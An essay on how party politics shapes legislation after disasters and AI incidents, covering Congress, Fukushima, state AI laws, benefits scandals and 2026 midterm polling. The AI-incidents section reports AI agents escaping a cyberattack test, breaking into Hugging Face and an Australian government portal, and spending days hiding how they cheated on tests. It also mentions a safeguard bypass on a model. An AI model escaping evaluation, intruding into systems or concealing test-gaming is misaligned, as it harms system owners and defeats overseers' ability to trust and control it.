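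AI could divide the parties in the same way. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, one party might want to restrict powerful models, while the other might conclude that American companies need fewer restrictions to build better defences. In that case, more AI bills would not mean more demand for safety rules. But the parties' positions on AI are not yet as fixed as their positions on guns, so an early accident is less likely to split them.

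Congress has also divided after industrial disasters. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) studied House votes on bills tied to five events, including the Exxon Valdez spill and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. On average, representatives were less likely to take the pro-environment side on these bills than on others. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to move toward the pro-environment side.

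The bills themselves may explain part of that average. Kahn points out that environmentalists might propose more ambitious measures after a disaster, and these would get fewer votes. The data also leave out some lopsided votes, such as a 350 to 10 vote for more money to train nuclear inspectors. Still, eight months after Three Mile Island, the House rejected a six-month halt to new reactor construction permits by 254 votes to 135. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and President Jimmy Carter's administration opposed the halt. But on the same day, the House voted to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met its safety rules.

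### Major laws under divided government

Political scientists disagree about whether divided government reduces lawmaking in general. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew used journalists' end-of-year reviews and later judgments by policy experts to identify 267 important laws passed between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed an average of 12.8 of these laws per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government. Mayhew concluded from this small difference that party control hardly mattered.

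Sarah Binder objected that counting laws ignores how many the country needed. A Congress that passes laws on 12 of 20 pressing issues fails on 40 percent of them, while one that does so on 12 of 30 fails on 60 percent, but a simple count would treat them as equal. In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), Binder used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues of each period and found that Congress left more of them unresolved under divided government. Disagreement between the two chambers and a shortage of moderates also increased gridlock.

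The oil spill cases fit Binder's fuller explanation. Disagreements between the House and Senate blocked the bill for years under both unified and divided government. A lawyer who worked on the 1990 law told Mulkern that Congress had so many moderates then that it seemed to have four parties. It has far fewer now, so the laws passed under divided government in 1990 may make a similar AI law in 2027 look easier to pass than it would be.

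Neither Mayhew nor Binder analyzed laws that followed disasters separately. Divided government could be less of an obstacle to legislation after a disaster, because both parties want to be seen acting, or more of one, because each can blame the other.

### How parties responded to Fukushima

The meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 offer a test outside the United States, since politicians in many countries were responding to the same disaster. In Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition had recently extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years, but within days of the disaster it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to close temporarily. Less than two weeks later, Merkel's party lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg after almost 58 years, and the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades, took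 over the state government. In June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022.

After the nuclear accident in Japan, German voters could blame Merkel's coalition for keeping similar plants open at home, though not for the accident itself, and the Greens were ready to benefit if they did. The governing parties responded by adopting much of their opponents' policy. An American president who had fought state AI laws might face similar pressure after an AI disaster abroad, but no American party has a reputation on AI like the one the Greens had on nuclear power.

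Parties in other countries responded differently. About three months after the accident, Britain's coalition government confirmed eight possible sites for new reactors, and the main opposition party also favoured nuclear power. In Japan, the governing party and its main rivals agreed in June 2012 to create a more independent nuclear regulator, although the opposition controlled the upper house. Six months later, voters returned the Liberal Democratic Party to power. It had governed while Japan built most of its reactors, and it wanted to restart them.

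These countries also differed in their energy supplies and in how much people already distrusted nuclear power, so party competition is only part of the explanation. But knowing the accident's severity would not have helped anyone predict which of these policies a government would choose.

### Drawing a fair sample of disasters

The article *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* describes a pattern of crises followed by legislation. It pairs Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State, with the law on toxic waste sites, and the Exxon Valdez spill with the oil law. Both pairings are accurate, but the article omits the Argo Merchant oil spill. Someone who studied only the disasters that led to laws would conclude that a large oil spill almost guarantees one. The seven cases in the table include some that didn't lead to laws, but all seven are famous, so they aren't a representative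 sample either.

Researchers could design a better study by choosing disasters without looking at what Congress did next. They could list every American industrial accident, fraud or product failure since 1975 that passed a fixed threshold, such as ten deaths or $500 million in damage. If they select events by news coverage, they should avoid counting coverage generated by a fight in Congress. They could measure only the first ten days of coverage, as Luca and colleagues did, before legislators have had much time to act.

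For each event, researchers would record every relevant bill over the next three years, each party's position, any changes of party control, and whether any resulting law strengthened or weakened the rules. People who didn't know the outcome should judge how clear the culprit was, whether a bill was ready, and how strongly the industry objected. Otherwise, knowing that a law passed might make the industry's opposition seem weaker than it was.

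Such a study would need many disasters. If laws followed 50 percent of disasters under one form of party control and 30 percent under the other, researchers would need about 93 disasters under each, or 186 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many large national disasters. Adding state disasters would help, since governors and legislatures provide many more combinations of party control.

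## AI incidents and the lawmakers who responded

Most disasters that led to federal laws took a year or two to do so. Many serious AI incidents are more recent than that, so it is too early to say which will lead to legislation. But politicians have already chosen whom to blame, introduced dozens of bills and, for a few kinds of harm, passed laws.

### Two House bills on the same day

AI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face announced the breach in mid-July 2026, and on 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House.

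A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit an AI model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and one that had never built a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day. The homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, so an administration that disliked the law could interpret it narrowly.

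The FRONTIER Act arrived on the same day, but it was at most partly a response to the break-in. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill's sponsors had taken it from the Great American AI Act, a much larger draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan had released on 4 June. Like the oil spill bill of 1989, it existed before the accident that drew attention to it. Lieu and Moran may also have started writing their bill before July, since few legislators can draft a system of federal penalties in a week.

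In June, the Trump administration in effect switched off two AI models without any new law. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. An administration can evidently oppose binding AI rules and still act forcefully against an AI company. Acting case by case also suits a president who wants to avoid blame, because no statute lists the dangers the president was supposed to prevent.

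### The September inquiries

The Senate took about seven weeks longer to respond. On 10 September, Josh Hawley announced an investigation of OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Both cited the break-in, but Hawley's letter also quoted that week's warnings from Anthropic's staff, so the break-in alone might not have been enough to prompt his investigation.

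Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Hawley faulted OpenAI for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also objected that the company had redacted important details from its published account, and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October. One, according to Kapko, was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, and that it was strengthening its security.

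Altman declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, so senators heard mainly from outside researchers. Chris Painter, whose organisation METR had examined the break-in, told them that about 700 of roughly 10,000 agents took part and that the agents spent days hiding how they cheated on the tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

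Existing law may already cover some of this. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for no money, only a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported. Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified, thought negligence and product-liability law might also apply, but he expected years of confusing cases unless Congress clarified the law.

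Van Hollen came closest to asking about the government's own role, because his request implied that federal agencies didn't have enough information to judge the risk. But neither senator blamed the Trump administration for that in the letters that reporters described.

### What Congress had passed by December

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. The most restrictive came from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that they wanted to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

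Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none of them had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill that week on who pays for data centers' electricity. By early December, Congress had passed neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

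According to the clarity argument, a governing party will back rules because voters would otherwise blame it for AI harms. Some Republicans did back rules, but their leaders gave them little help. A Senate subcommittee chair can investigate a company without asking party leaders, but a bill needs floor time, which those leaders control. A party can therefore have several loud critics of AI companies and still not pass a bill to regulate them.

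Democrats didn't behave quite as expected either. Lieu and Trahan wrote bills with Republicans, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only wanted to campaign on the grievance. But it is easy to co-sponsor a bill that has little chance of a vote, and Democrats could still campaign on the failure to pass it.

Democrats demanded more after they won Congress. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on 1 December 2026, Trahan wrote that the FRONTIER Act's requirements had once seemed "the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress" but were now "table stakes". Trahan's revised version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government pause a model whose developer had failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Trahan attributes the changes to months of consultation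 and to new dangers, such as AI systems that improve their own successors. Those may be the real reasons, but the election also made it easier for a Democrat to ask for more.

### Children, deepfakes and chatbots

Congress has acted on one AI harm, the spread of fake nude images. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of her and spread them on social media. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

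The law punishes the person who publishes the image and puts a duty on the platform, but requires almost nothing of the company that made the tool, so nobody had to settle who was to blame for the technology. It also protects children from a long-familiar kind of abuse. A law about rogue agents would have to regulate developers directly, to guard against a danger most voters have never encountered.

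The European Union went further and banned the tools. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. A ban on such systems took effect in December (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). But the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Those duties mostly cover harms that the public had not seen.

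States passed laws in response to the deaths of minors who had confided in chatbots. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in August 2025. That October, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires companion chatbots to respond safely to talk of suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from many chatbots.

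In Washington, Hawley invited bereaved parents to testify, then joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in proposing to ban AI companions for minors. Parents make powerful witnesses, and the companies they blame are unpopular. Even so, a broader bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled in Congress. Child protection has had more influence on proposals to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would leave state protections for minors in place, and Trump's 2025 order told officials to exempt child safety laws from the preemption bill they were to draft.

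### When the victim or the culprit is a government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The governing Labor Party had good reason to move first, as it did. An opposition could ask why a government portal was so easy to enter, and a government already criticizing OpenAI can respond by pointing to the company's role. Any new law will still need votes from outside Labor, which has no majority in the Senate.

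Blaming a company is much harder when the government itself used the AI. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military chose targets with the help of Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) recounts press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. By late November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

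Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs better records. If officers ignored warnings, it needs to discipline or replace them. Only the third explanation leads to rules about AI, and those would bind the Pentagon more than the developers. Democrats who want to hold Trump responsible might prefer to play down the software, since a faulty program would give the administration something else to blame. The Minab strike has had less effect on the debate over AI safety law than a break-in that killed nobody, although far more people died at Minab than in any other incident described here.

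### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill, and the House passed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

Senators were less united than that vote suggests. Cruz had championed the ban and nearly agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then withdrew, partly to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and the ban no longer had enough support to survive. Cruz joined almost every other senator in voting to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors had also written to Congress against the ban, so Republican senators who supported it risked a dispute in their home states.

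*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports on the next attempt at preemption, and Broadband Breakfast covers most of the later ones.

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the tax and spending bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November–December 2025 | A similar ban in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
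| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Justice Department joined a suit over Colorado's law; no court ruled before the state replaced it |
| March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze in the draft Great American AI Act | Sponsors moved its safety rules into a separate bill |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
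| July 2026 | Narrower preemption in the FRONTIER Act | No vote; Trahan now wants stronger state laws to survive |

The June draft shows how preemption can divide the party that wants regulation. The 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more than any federal law requires. In return, states would have had to stop enforcing their laws on AI development for three years. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

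The administration has had more success threatening states than persuading Congress. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mostly on telling people when AI is in use. Democrats also controlled both chambers of the legislature. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had had doubts about the original law since the day he signed it, so the lawsuits weren't the only pressure for change.

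### Republicans against their president

Trump's statements about AI were inconsistent in the autumn of 2026. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

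His tone changed more than his policy. Neither the task force nor September's voluntary accord bound any company, which fits theories of blame avoidance. Both also leave room for a deal if Congress sends a bill in 2027.

Other Republicans wanted more regulation. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, proposed to "slow down development of AI" until the government could catch up, and to halt new data centers in the state for a year. Ken Paxton, the nominee in Texas, promoted his lawsuits against social media companies and called for limits on how chatbots interact with minors, but took no position on the risks from the most advanced models. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) contrasts them with Trump, who wrote that communities opposed to data centers "want to be backwards and poor".

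Republicans disagree about AI regulation for several reasons. Hawley and Paxton built their reputations partly on fighting technology companies, so AI companies are another opponent for them. Governors and state legislators don't want the federal government to override their laws. Candidates in competitive states need votes from people who dislike data centers. Trump, by contrast, has made AI investment part of his economic record, and he answers for competition with China more directly than any senator does.

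A split like this may protect individual Republicans. Hobolt and colleagues found that voters judge a government more on its performance when it is cohesive, and a senator who has criticised AI companies can plausibly deny responsibility for the president's policy. Opponents therefore try to tie Republicans to the president. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat running against Rogers, argued that Rogers would put "whatever Donald Trump wants" ahead of voters. If such attacks work, a Republican gains little from proposing AI rules unless the president accepts them.

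### The case against new rules

Opponents of regulation mostly argue that it would do more harm than good, not that AI is harmless. Their best-known argument is about China. Trump says regulation would put American developers at a disadvantage, and Joni Ernst told the September hearing, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." On this view, powerful AI will arrive whatever Congress does, and the United States can only influence who builds it first. If China built it first, Americans would face the same dangers from systems they had no control over.

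They also object to a patchwork of state laws. A company that serves the whole country would have to satisfy up to 50 sets of rules, which a start-up can afford less easily than Google. One large state could also set policy for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators. Obernolte makes a version of this argument while supporting federal rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting oversight "without undermining American innovation", with the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

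Others think that regulators would act too early and prevent benefits that nobody could later count. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. A delayed drug or a company that never started makes no headlines, so voters rarely blame politicians for overregulating. People who hold this view expect blame after an accident to push legislators to pass too many rules.

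The China argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. It is much weaker against requiring incident reports or an off switch, which would slow developers very little. Ernst herself wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. Trahan replies that California has regulated frontier AI since January 2026 and is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. That is a fair point, but the California law is less than a year old and mainly requires disclosure, so it can't show what a stricter law would do.

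The objection to a patchwork of state AI rules counts against those rules only if Congress passes a federal law to replace them. This is why Democrats keep asking what they would get in exchange for giving up state rules.

### What the states did

California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI systems in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in. California's law makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Illinois later became the first state to require annual independent safety audits of the companies, according to Trahan. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states.

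None of these lawmakers waited for a disaster. California had already enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But Democratic control didn't guarantee strict rules. Newsom vetoed a tougher frontier AI bill in 2024, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, weakened the RAISE Act before signing it.

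Republican-led states have regulated AI too, usually to prevent a harm that is easy to picture. Tennessee protected musicians' voices in 2024. The next year, Utah required chatbots that offer mental health support to disclose that they are not human, and Texas banned AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. These laws look more like a response to visible harm than California's does, because the people they protect are identifiable. A party that is reluctant to regulate the most powerful models may still regulate AI after an accident.

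### How an AI bill becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislators before most voters had an opinion about AI. In December 2021 they emailed all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also followed AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

In the survey, 65 percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similarly, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called social and ethical risks a major concern. But while 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38 percent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

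Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The sample was also small, with roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, so a gap between the parties has to reach about 17 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is larger than that, but the absence of a significant gap on urgency is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

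The laws themselves are more informative, because they show what happened when legislators had to vote.

| Law | Control of the state | What the debate was about | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Republican | Whether the public could inspect the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Democratic | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
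| Illinois 2021, amendment to the interview law | Democratic | Reporting applicants' race to the state | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance | Democratic | Racial discrimination | Party lines |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition by police and schools | Democratic | Several risks, including bias | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight: how its supporters define the problem, how strong a remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which older policy debate it resembles. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone. In Colorado, insurers and civil rights and consumer groups took opposite sides on the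 insurance bill. A year later, six academics testified for the stricter facial recognition bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and Republicans were split.

In Idaho, some legislators who had been sceptical of the bill became interested after a witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The lawsuit had nothing to do with criminal trials, but it persuaded them that the government's own software could go wrong. The bail industry also pushed for the bill, because risk scores threatened its business. A harm is more likely to lead to a law when a well-organised industry also wants one.

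All five laws passed under unified government, but the votes ranged from unanimous to strictly partisan, so party control can't explain the difference. These cases also can't show whether states with divided government pass fewer AI laws, because Jacobson and colleagues selected only laws that had passed. They cite a broader study of the states by Parinandi and colleagues (2024), in which unified government did not appear to explain which states adopted AI legislation, compared with conditions such as unemployment and inflation. The party and ideology of individual legislators played a growing part.

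Those two findings are consistent if early AI bills drew votes from both parties, because a bill that the minority party also supports doesn't depend much on who has the majority. Voting could become more partisan as lobbying becomes better organised and the parties take positions. Both studies cover a period with few widely known AI accidents, so they provide little evidence of what a governing party does when voters are angry.

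The federal response to the Hugging Face break-in has had most of the features that kept state bills bipartisan. Legislators described a new problem, loss of control, that was not associated with either party. Hawley's witnesses were mostly researchers, and the debate took place in a homeland security subcommittee, away from old arguments about discrimination or consumer protection. The remedies were also fairly modest at first, but Trahan's revised bill would let the government pause a company's models. Strong remedies of this kind divided state legislators, and the bill will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate.

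## Who lost elections after algorithmic and AI harms

Republican senators will have more reason to support an AI law in 2027 if they think AI helped defeat their colleagues in 2026. It may have in a few places, but the evidence is weaker than many winners claimed. Two older scandals are a clearer test because the governments ran the software themselves and couldn't easily blame a company.

### Benefits scandals in the Netherlands and Australia

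From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and staff checked the claims that scored highest. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, often over small errors in paperwork, and demanded large repayments. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned a month later.

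Voters barely punished the government. In the March 2021 election, Rutte's party gained a seat and remained the largest, while the four governing parties together rose from 76 to 78 of the 150 seats. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had helped expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9.

The scandal did damage individual careers. Eric Wiebes, a minister who had once overseen the tax authority, left immediately. Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the opposition Labour Party because he had been social affairs minister in the previous government. Voters had no obvious party to turn against because responsibility was spread across government and opposition, and the inquiry also criticised parliament and the courts. The election also took place during the pandemic, when many voters approved of Rutte's leadership. The cabinet lost little by resigning, since an election was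 already scheduled for two months later.

Some voters may have punished the governing parties later. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat who had pursued the scandal alongside Leijten, won about a third of his party's votes in 2021, then left to found a new party. It won 20 seats in 2023, when Rutte's party fell from 34 to 24. But migration and living costs dominated that campaign, and Omtzigt's party lost all its seats two years later.

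Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used a much simpler calculation. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The software would then calculate that they had been overpaid, and the government would demand repayment.

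Australia's Coalition of conservative parties had governed since 2013, so responsibility for Robodebt was clear. The Coalition still won the May 2019 election, more than two years after complaints about the scheme became national news. That November it conceded in court that the debt calculation was unlawful. It lost power in May 2022 to Labor, which had promised a royal commission into the scheme.

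Robodebt probably explains little of the Coalition's defeat. Labor's share of first-preference votes also fell, and the Coalition lost six wealthy city seats to independents who campaigned on climate change and political integrity. Few people in those seats claim benefits, although Robodebt may have added to a general impression that the government was dishonest.

By-elections give a more direct test. In July 2023, eight days after the royal commission published its report, Fadden held a by-election to replace Stuart Robert, a former minister the report had criticised for defending the scheme. The Coalition held the seat with a larger majority. In April it had lost the seat of another former Robodebt minister, Alan Tudge, but Tudge had also faced unrelated controversies.

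If voters punish governments more when responsibility is clear, they should have punished the Australian government more than the Dutch one. The Australian government did lose, but it had won in 2019, when responsibility was just as clear. In both countries, the people wrongly accused were a small minority, and many were poor. An AI failure that harmed middle-class voters could have a larger effect on elections.

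### Lost jobs and misplaced blame

Researchers have found better evidence that automation changes votes, although they have mostly studied industrial robots. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen estimated how many robots employers had added in each American local labour market, based on its mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. They found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where employers had added more robots, even after accounting for competition from imports. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years.

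That calculation calls for caution, because Trump won those three states by less than a percentage point each, so almost anything that slightly helped him could have decided the election. But Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, they report that people in 13 western European countries were more likely to support radical-right parties if their likely occupations left them more vulnerable to robots.

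In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu found in a 2016 survey of American voters that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour limits on immigration. Wu argues that they blamed foreigners for losses that machines had caused. The survey can't prove that, since the same workers may also have faced foreign competition that Wu's controls missed. If Wu is right, a governing party could lose votes over automation and respond with tariffs instead of regulating the technology.

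AI may be different because people talk about it far more than they ever did about factory robots. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard young union members in Michigan worry about what AI would do to careers they had just begun. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) also reports Mamo's view that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". In his view, they felt the world was changing too fast and that they were losing control of it.

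No published study appears to have measured whether places that lost jobs to AI voted differently in 2025 or 2026. Such a study would be hard to do because researchers would have to establish when automation had caused a job loss. Mamo pointed out that a law on AI-related layoffs would have to do the same.

### The vote against data centers

In 2026 many Americans could vote directly on one consequence of AI: data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. These had quickly become unpopular. A September 2025 poll cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found 44 percent of Americans in favour of building them and 42 percent against. By August 2026, 65 percent opposed having one in their own community, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). People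 usually object more to a local project, but the shift is probably too large to be explained by the difference in wording alone.

Mills cites a count in which opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) uses a broader list of 47 measures in ten states, of which opponents won 46. The table shows Lundry's averages for six types of measure. The only measure outside those types, in Perry, Ohio, required large data centers seeking tax breaks to post a bond first, and 87 percent voted for it.

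| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51 |

The last row is relevant to AI safety rules, which also impose procedures, such as audits and incident reports. The restrictive side's only defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Voters may not have connected these rules with data centers, because the ballots didn't mention data centers. The Perry result suggests that conditions can be very popular when people know whom they will restrict.

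These votes don't show that the whole country wants to ban data centers, because people were probably angrier than average in places where residents had gathered signatures for a ballot measure. The votes also show little about views on AI safety, because a data center can raise electricity bills even if every AI system inside it works perfectly. In a TrueDot poll that Lundry cites, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent who named harms from AI itself.

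### Why one poll found 1 percent and another 56 percent

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in the firm's post-election poll AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." Yet Trahan wrote that voters in exit polls had called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted for Congress. She didn't name the polls, but the NBC exit poll fits her description, as does the one in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Television networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so both results may come from the same poll.

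Both claims can be true, because the pollsters asked different questions.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to their vote for Congress | 56% said crucial (23%) or major (33%) |
| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centers mattered to their vote | About 25% said crucial |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in their vote, from 15 | 3% chose data centers |
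| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |

In the first two polls, voters could call as many issues important as they liked. Lundry reports that in the NBC exit poll, 90 percent of voters called corruption crucial or major, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. With the 56 percent for AI and data centers, these figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. If such a voter had to choose only one, it would usually be something other than AI.

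Buchanan's result is typical of polls that force a choice. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 1 percent of voters picked AI from a list as the country's biggest issue, and 4 percent picked it first or second. In May, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) also found that 1 percent of likely voters in competitive House districts wanted AI to be Congress's top priority. Results also depend on how the issues are labeled, since someone angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bill may choose "cost of living" even when "artificial intelligence" is on the list.

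TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly dividing its sample in two. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said they had. OpenAI's funding of the poll doesn't explain this 24-point gap between two halves of the same sample, though the company would presumably have welcomed a low number.

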